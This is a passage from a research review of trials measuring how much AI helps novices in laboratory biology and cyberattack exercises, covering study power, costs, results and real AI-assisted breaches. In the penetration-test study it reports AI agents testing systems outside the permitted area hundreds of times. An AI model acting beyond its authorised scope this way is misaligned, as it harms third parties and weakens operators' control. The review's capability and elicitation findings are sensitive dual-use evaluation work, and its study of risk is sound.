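where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For n = 76, this gives √(0.176 / 76), or about 0.048. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 7.9 percentage points. The true difference is only 6.6 points, so the trial would usually miss it. Under the normal approximation, the chance of detecting it is about 39%.

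To raise the power to 80%, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which is about 250, or 500 people in all. Ruling out a doubling takes even more. If AI truly made no difference, a trial would need roughly 360 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift was less than twofold.

Active Site had planned a stronger trial. It chose the sample size to give 90% power, expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. According to Parry and colleagues, the median respondent predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, while the median virologist predicted 30% and 40%. A lower success rate without AI makes the same proportional uplift much harder to detect, as the table shows for a doubling.

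| Success without AI | Success with AI | Power with 76 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planners' estimate) | 37.6% | 84% | 68 |
| 12% (median prediction) | 24% | 62% | 124 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 13.2% | 39% | 250 |

At a success rate of 1%, a trial would need about 1,800 people per group to detect a doubling. This is a serious problem when studying the most severe harms, where even a small chance of success matters.

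The required size also depends on which effects an evaluator is willing to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give an uplift of at least fivefold (U ≥ 5) as an example. The Active Site trial was more than large enough by that standard, which requires around 50 people per group. But fivefold is a high bar, and an uplift half that size could still matter. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat trial with success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

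Researchers disagree about whether a trial should guard more against false alarms or against missing a dangerous model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In a one-sided test, that level would cut the power in the worked example from 39% to about 11%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gupta and colleagues used that correction, and also required an improvement of at least 10% of the scale both in new plans and in revised ones. Failing these tests is only weak evidence that a model is safe,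 although passing them all is strong evidence of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about releasing a model, since developers can remove unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo an attack.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects the pursuit of statistical power. After a pilot with volunteers, the research team concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than test for a yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can show why novices fail and whether a better model would probably help, but not how often novices succeed, which is needed to estimate the skill floor.

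### What a trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, who helped to run it and wrote about it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That cost is comparable to those of leading biology question sets, two of which he puts at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6.2 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations, a greater obstacle than money.

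A shortage of time is harder to fix with money. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and it added new models to the AI group's tools during the study, one of them only four days before the end. The results therefore reflect access to a changing set of models and cannot show how much any one of them helped.

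## What novices achieved with AI in biology

In trials, novices did several times better with AI than with the internet alone on written biology tasks, such as answering hard virology questions or drafting a laboratory protocol. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the full workflow no more often than those without it.

The first studies using written tasks, in 2024, found little benefit. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by RAND, compared teams that planned attacks with and without chatbots, and reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half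 of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which may explain some of the difference. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive.

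### Written tasks

The models of 2025 helped novices much more. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, so 4.16 is best read as a multiple of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of about three and a half.

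The available models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

The gain varied between tests. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 on troubleshooting questions in virology, and from 0.10 to 0.41 on questions about working with human pathogens. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 0.17 to 0.78. To get a virology or pathogen question right, participants had to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. The AI group also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so the strict marking did not cause the gain.

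Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. On the pathogen questions, the experts averaged 0.31, about 0.10 below the novices with AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half. The experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, so some might have closed the gap with the same amount of time. The result still shows that novices with AI can match specialists who have less time, a large improvement on what novices managed alone.

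All these results except the coding score come from the ten non-technical participants, who worked through about 200 questions, usually with two people per question. Each person worked both with and without AI, so an unusually able participant would have raised both averages. The comparison is therefore fairly sound for these ten people, but they are too few to represent novices in general. Each coding task had about 15 participants, some working with AI and the others without it.

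AI gave no advantage on one task, a long virology design exercise in which participants scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Both groups had received the published paper that contained the key information, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned the exercise from finding the right source into interpreting it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from using AI as a search tool. This explanation is tentative because few people did the exercise and the organisers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

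An analysis of participants' written responses suggests a different source of uplift. People with AI corrected major errors in their work more often, by an estimated 37 percentage points, with an interval of 6 to 67. AI access did not significantly change how often they did research or explained things for themselves. Language models labelled the responses, so the estimate also depends on how well they judged what counted as a major error.

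On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models working alone scored 0.61, while novices using them scored 0.42. On the pathogen questions, their scores were almost equal. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that most participants tried to check what the models told them. Checking usually helps, but someone who can't tell which answers are good may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

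Novices were also overconfident. Those who reported being 100% confident scored only about 0.45 on average with AI and 0.35 without it. A confident mistake matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because it can waste a week's work.

AISI found a similar gain on a task closer to practical work. It asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI counts a protocol as infeasible if it is missing an essential component. It tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

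AISI did not publish the success rates behind this odds ratio, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If 10% of people wrote a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would raise that to about 34%, while a starting rate of 50% would rise to about 82%. AISI also did not name the models or say how many people took part, although its report covers models released up to October 2025.

Companies have run their own written trials before releasing models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and this result contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic has since recruited biologists with doctorates for such trials, so the later results are more informative about experts than about novices.

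### Laboratory work

The core workflow in the eight-week Active Site trial had three tasks: growing human cells, molecular cloning, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

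The table gives Active Site's published results for each task. The last column, calculated from the number of people who succeeded, shows how AI access changed the odds of success. A value above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.8 |
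| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.7 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.8 |

If the expertise floor is the skill that gives a 50% chance of completing the core workflow in eight weeks, both groups were far below it, but if a 5% chance is enough, the novices had roughly reached it even without AI. This applies only to the trial's simplified workflow. Active Site notes that its harmless virus is generally considered easier to build than influenza, and the researchers also simplified some tasks, particularly cloning.

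The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison deserves less weight because having AI may have affected who stayed in the trial. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one could have reached significance by chance.

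The timing of the successes also suggests that AI helped with cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, but the other group did not reach that point until day 45. People with AI also needed fewer attempts. With a longer trial, the slower group might have partly caught up in cell culture. On the harder tasks, which most people did not have time to finish, more weeks could instead have let the AI group build on its early progress and finish.

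Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together. Their statistical model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so that results on one task help estimate the effects on the others, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range and about an 86% chance that AI helped at all.

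The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. It also relies on the five tasks being similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for the others. Most of the successes came from cell culture and pipetting, and AI may affect cloning differently, where the main problem was bad information.

The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as choosing the right materials. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. These 21 results are not independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up at every later step. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending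 on the task.

People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning task. Without AI, nine produced the virus and 14 completed the cloning task. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have completed both. Four people with AI and five without it completed both tasks and cell culture. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a few novices were able or persistent enough to succeed with or without AI.

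### Where the AI advice failed

The models failed most clearly at cloning. They could give useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the group without AI, but they were no faster to submit a correct one.

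AISI found a similar weakness when it tested models without human participants. The models could find genetic sequences in online databases, even from general instructions, but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a circular piece of DNA. One mistake was joining the sequences in the wrong order. The cloning failures therefore cannot be entirely the novices' fault.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI group's disappointment was probably due more to the models than to the difficulty of the work.

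*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a more encouraging result for AI from a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, the precursor of insulin. On their first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than these people would have achieved alone.

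The team's observations of participants are the more useful part of the pilot. In preliminary work with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to text. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix the problem with nonexistent buttons, but participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

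AISI has also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates, named no models and did not say how a group without AI performed. Without that comparison, the finding can't show how much the model contributed. The novices who used the model more may also have been more persistent, which alone could explain why they did better.

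In the Active Site trial, the amount of AI use did not clearly predict success at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success. The interval, 0.71 to 2.73, includes both no effect and a fairly strong benefit, so this result may not conflict with the earlier finding.

### Why the written gains did not carry over

AI helped more with written work than in the laboratory. Zhang's participants and Active Site's both had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference must come from the tasks, the people, how they used the models, or chance, and not from the age of the models.

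Chance accounts for some of the difference between the two studies, since the laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit on the core workflow. The trial is less likely to have missed an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured. If 6.6% of people would succeed without AI, as in the trial, and AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with AI should have finished, but only four did.

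Cell culture allows a better test because more than half of the participants succeeded. The odds ratio was 1.8, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which excludes 4.16 but not the lower part of the range that Zhang and colleagues reported. AI therefore probably had a smaller effect in the laboratory than on the written questions, though the gap may be narrower than the headline figures suggest.

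Another possible explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot can describe but cannot easily teach, though this does not explain the pattern across tasks very well. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet most people succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help. Cloning went badly from the start, when participants had to choose their materials. The popularity of YouTube does support the explanation, because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

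This was surprising given the plans for the trial. Based on pilot simulations, the Active Site team had expected AI to help most with cloning, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. The actual rates were 18% without AI and 16% with it. They had expected cell culture to show the smallest gain of the three core tasks, from 53% to 58%, but its gain was the largest in percentage points. Manual skill may have limited how many people finished, but it was apparently not the main reason that AI failed to help with cloning.

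Wrong output from the models fits the cloning results better. A model can score well on a test and still be unreliable over a whole project, because each test answer is scored separately. If a project needs five answers in a row and each has a 60% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 8% of the time. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts, but retrying helps only if people can work out what went wrong, which is hard for novices.

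Poor use of AI probably also contributed, as it did in the written study. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although AISI found that by mid-2025 models could outperform experts at troubleshooting from pictures of laboratory work. These participants may have missed useful advice, but people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Counting images or words does not show whether someone asked good questions. The review of participants' conversations by Rodriguez and colleagues gives more direct evidence that these models performed badly when given poor prompts. Righetti writes in his account for METR (2026) that the trial measured the combined effect of the models' ability and the participants' skill at using them, so a low result may underestimate what people could do with the same models once they had more practice or better tools.

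Bad output from the model and poor use of it by novices are hard to separate, because novices are less likely than experts to notice a wrong answer. Together, these two problems seem to explain the cloning results best, while the lack of visual demonstration probably mattered more for the physical tasks.

The conditions of the trial may also have held novices back, because participants could not study the tasks or use their AI tools outside the scheduled sessions. A real operator might have months to learn and might know someone with laboratory experience, but would have to find the equipment and materials that the trial supplied. It is unclear whether these differences make the trial's success rates too low or too high as a guide to real projects.

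Later models may also change the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* mentions biology-specific systems that have since reduced errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, the kind that held people back most in cloning. If cloning was mainly an information problem, better models could raise the success rate quickly, even if novices' manual skills stay the same. However, the gaps in the Anthropic fellows' plans with Claude Mythos 5.1 showed that better models do not solve everything.

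Writing for METR, Righetti proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year, and more often over time, to check whether the written tests used between trials are still a good guide. The 2025 trial provides a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. He suggests this baseline would make an uplift of 15 percentage points in a future trial easier to interpret. On the core workflow, that uplift would mean a success rate of about 22% instead of 7%.

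## What novices achieved with AI in cyberattack exercises

Unlike laboratory procedures, cyberattack exercises take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can both explain them and carry them out. RAND tested both kinds of help on the same exercises. Novices using 2025 chatbots almost always failed the harder ones, but by April 2026 an off-the-shelf agent could complete the whole set with hardly any human help.

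### The trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and let half of them use AI. The models tested included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

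The challenges made up three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant for either group.

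A gain of 18 points sounds large, but a trial of this size could easily produce it by chance. If the two tiers were equally large, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With completion rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

√(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.11

so the 95% confidence interval extends about 22 points either way. The true gain for novices could then be anything from slightly negative to about 40 points. The 13-point gap between the tiers is even less certain, at plus or minus about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

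AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison excludes everyone who failed, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would lower the AI group's measured speed and the comparison would understate the time saved.

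### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than an equal boost at every step.

This kind of help would matter on an easy chain but hardly at all on a hard one. In a hypothetical five-step chain, half the novices pass the first step without AI, and 80% of those remaining pass each later step, so about 20% finish. If AI raises the first figure to 75% and changes nothing else, about 31% finish. But if only 20% pass each later step, about one novice in a thousand finishes with or without AI, and no trial of a practical size would detect the difference. The RAND results fit this pattern, although the harder chains may simply have been too hard for the chatbots.

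Trial participants can give up without consequence, whereas a determined criminal might have got past the first steps without AI. If the early gain came from motivation rather than skill, it would therefore overstate how much AI helps a determined criminal. But many people who might try hacking out of curiosity or greed are probably no more determined than the participants. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer.

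The student in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* had a similar experience. She studied computer science at the University of Klagenfurt and was one of the study's two authors. Before the study, she hadn't known how to start on a hacking challenge. She found the AI framework most useful for giving her an overview of possible approaches and a sensible order for trying them. She used it mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were already old when the study came out.

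*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* compared her with earlier competitors on five challenges, and she solved four of them. The people surveyed averaged under two hours on one beginner's challenge, but she took seven because the framework couldn't use a necessary tool properly and she had to do part of the work by hand. She took four hours to solve the challenge rated hardest, about half the average time a handful of competitors reported. She failed to solve a cryptography challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts. She generally tried more strategies than the others and spent less time on each.

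Her success is weak evidence of what the general public could do. She had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, so she had technical skill even though she lacked hacking skill. She also reported her own progress.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested a more basic form of help. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who rely on programs written by others, and the study tested whether AI could write those programs instead. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. The group with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

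A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less clear. It estimated that a person with the code would get further than a person without it 59% of the time (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no effect. This analysis had little power because there were only eight tasks, so it does not contradict the first, though an extra step is still much less than a completed attack.

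Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers benefited most. Among participants who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the ranking came from their scores without AI, some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

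### The same exercises with an agent

In RAND's second study, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues repeated the exercises with Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, so nearly all the technical knowledge the exercises required must have come from the model. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the exercises. They also expect installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can guide people through it.

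That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the test, because researchers stood in for novices. They intervened only to work around hung processes, but they knew the challenges were solvable and could probably tell a stalled program from a slow one. A beginner might stop too early or misread an error message. Researchers could test the conclusion by giving Claude Code to people like those in the first trial and counting how many succeed.

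The study also can't show which improvement mattered most, because the model, the software and the division of labour all changed together. The 2025 participants got advice from a chatbot and had to carry out the steps themselves. In 2026, a newer model worked inside a scaffold that let it run commands and react to the results. Separating the effects of these changes would take further tests, such as running an older model in the newer scaffold.

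A few successful runs do not establish a reliable success rate. Three successes in three attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate as low as 37%. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the run took less time and money than it would have from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, since an agent might likewise build on an earlier break-in that a company had only partly cleaned up.

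Nobody was defending the systems in these exercises, which is their largest difference from a real attack. A company's security staff might notice an intruder and shut off access, and they may have AI too. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They still consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems (those missing available security fixes) "very soon, if not now". Neglected systems are the least likely to be monitored, so the lack of defenders weakens this claim less than it would weaken a claim about a well-run bank.

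### What a person adds to an agent

If an agent can do everything alone, the operator's skill no longer matters. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Automation* with a more open-ended task. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to reveal a network's weaknesses. Participants had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as they could. They had to decide for themselves where to look, and there was no single hidden answer.

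The researchers matched participants in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The other member worked without a language model. Two security experts rated the severity of each weakness, and these ratings determined the scores.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
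|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and had more findings. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND's first trial produced, even though this study had only about a quarter as many people. Matching participants and recording partial progress in the scores probably helped. The tools were also about a year newer.

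These participants weren't beginners in RAND's sense, since all 40 broke into the outer part of the network, even without AI. The agent's score when it worked alone is more relevant to the minimum skill needed. That score was well above the average for people without AI and somewhat above the average for people with it, so someone who only started the agent could have outscored a typical tester working without AI.

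But the agent did not reach the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together made progress that was difficult for either alone. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears because the agent ran only once. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the network, so an agent with the same success rate would fail a single run about one time in three.

The participants' interactions with the agent are better evidence that they contributed something. All 20 began by handing it the whole task, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, or about 57 times each. Almost half of the interventions specified the next step. The largest share came after the first break-in, when there were more directions to choose from. Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher, although they may also have been more skilled or committed.

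The highest score, 158, went to a participant working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Participants without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them rated high or critical.

The table's last row counts attempts against systems outside the permitted area. People with AI made 505, compared with eight by people without it, though four participants accounted for most of the 505. Such attempts are a serious failing in an authorised test. A criminal would not care about permission, but stray activity could alert a defender, and an operator who doesn't understand what the agent is doing would find it hard to control.

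### When AI narrows the gap between novices and experts

The RAND trial suggested larger gains for novices, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams in the hacking competition that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Most of this apparent disagreement disappears when speed and the number of challenges solved are compared separately.

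Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, compares the 120 teams that used human-supervised AI agents with the 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. The table shows the AI teams' solve rate, and their speed on the challenges they solved, as multiples of the human-only teams' results.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
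|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the rankings, while its advantage in speed grew. The claim that AI hindered rookies comes from another finding, that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Hack The Box blamed this on agents getting stuck in unproductive loops without strong oversight. The company also found that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges, which matters more than speed for measuring the minimum skill needed.

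The slowness may partly reflect which teams were counted, since the speed figures cover only teams that solved a given challenge. If AI let weak teams finish challenges that similar human-only teams never finished, the average would include the AI teams' slow successes but leave out the human-only teams' failures. The overall speed figure is also somewhat uncertain. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average, while the briefing reports that they were 43% faster.

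As in the RAND trial, a good part of the AI teams' advantage came from getting started. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of only 1.7.

These results don't reliably show how AI affected the performance of teams of a given skill. Teams chose whether to use agents, and those that took the trouble to connect one to the competition may have been more skilled or more committed than the many human-only teams that solved nothing. Hack The Box also sorted teams by their ranking in the competition rather than by skill measured beforehand, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent would count as elite. If Hack The Box took the top 5% separately within each group, the elite AI figures describe only six teams.

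The ratio also shrinks partly because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human-only teams already solve 60%, no team can do more than 1.67 times as well. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, so its advice to retain elite staff and train everyone else in AI also suits its business.

A follow-up, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, found that 17 of the top 25 teams at its 2026 competition for company security teams had agent accounts, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Strong teams were clearly quicker to adopt agents, though Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused their success.

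Whether AI appears to even out skill differences also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose AI helps everyone equally, multiplying each person's odds of success by 2.7, a one-point shift on the logistic curve with k = 1.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

On an easy task, which half of novices and 90% of technical people complete unaided, novices gain 23 points and technical people gain 6, so AI seems to narrow the gap. On a harder task, which 1% of novices and 50% of technical people complete unaided, novices gain less than 2 points and technical people gain 23, so AI seems to widen it. RAND's figures of 18 and 5 points come from its easiest chain. If most technical participants could finish that chain without AI, AI may have helped both groups about equally.

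Who benefits from AI also varies between exercises, probably with how much judgement the task leaves to the operator. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the operator is given the target, and finding a hidden piece of text confirms success. An agent can keep trying until it finds the text, and the operator doesn't need to understand how. A penetration test requires choices about what to pursue and whether a result is real, so an experienced person has more to contribute. As agents get better at making those choices, more tasks should become like capture-the-flag challenges, a change that took less than a year on RAND's exercises.

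### Attackers whose skill investigators could judge

Real attacks can show whether unskilled people succeed against systems that their owners want to protect. In the clearest case in 2026, an attacker breached 14 companies with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that the agents did the laborious work and that the attacker left serious gaps in the operation. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, also described the attacker as an amateur, but both articles cover the same case and should count as one piece of evidence.

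Prompts are good evidence of a person's skill because they record what that person contributed. Investigators have traditionally had to judge attackers by their techniques, which becomes unreliable once an agent chooses the techniques. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) covers a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites for $50. The sophistication suggested by the title could have come from the operator, the model or whoever built the agents, and it isn't possible to tell which from the attack alone.

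An earlier and better-known case also leaves the attacker's skill unclear. In mid-2025 a lone attacker used Claude Code against 17 organisations over about three months and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded half a million dollars. *No Attacker, No Provider* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's report on the case, says the attacker "did not need years of hacking experience", which may be true but is the blog's inference. An experienced criminal might also hand the work to an agent to save time, so one person attacking 17 organisations is as much a sign of saved labour as of missing skill.

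Much of the reporting is about labour and money. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, reports that Anthropic described an attack in which agents did nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider. If an attack becomes cheap enough, small companies that were never worth a skilled hacker's time become targets, even if the number of capable hackers stays the same. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports on attackers with few resources, who are not necessarily unskilled. Google's threat researchers found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks.

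Skilled people remain important in some of these operations. For example, somebody had to build the agent that orchestrated the espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or may credibly have used it. A human did most of the work in 197 of them, with AI assisting. AI worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

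In the database, the share of incidents in which AI did a substantial part of the attack work rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. These incidents include frauds with cloned voices and faked video as well as break-ins. The database grades the evidence that AI was involved but doesn't grade the attacker's skill, though one entry from March 2025 is for a "novice malware builder" whose AI use it rates as confirmed.

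Incident reports can show that a novice has succeeded, but not how often novices succeed, because nobody counts the ones who try and fail. The success rate may be 50% if the attacker who breached 14 companies was one of two beginners to attempt something similar, or 0.01% if 10,000 tried. Careless beginners are also easier to catch than professionals, so they may be overrepresented among the attackers whose prompts investigators have read.

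## Testing a model at graded levels of elicitation effort

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and reports of real attacks leave out the people who tried and failed. Evaluators can get a quicker, rougher estimate of the expertise floor without recruiting novices. They give a model the same tasks several times, put more work into elicitation each time, and record the skill, hours and money each level takes. The lowest level at which the model succeeds suggests who could get the same result.

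The table shows invented results for a model that attempts a task 20 times at each level. Each level keeps the methods of the previous one and adds more.

| Level of effort | Skill needed | Time and money | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Everyday computer use | Minutes, $1 | 0 |
| Expert prompting | Knowledge of the task's field and of AI models | One day, $20 | 2 |
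| Standard tools | Installing an off-the-shelf agent | Two days, $100 | 9 |
| Custom scaffold | Software engineering | Three weeks, $5,000 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning | Machine-learning engineering | Six weeks, $30,000 | 16 |

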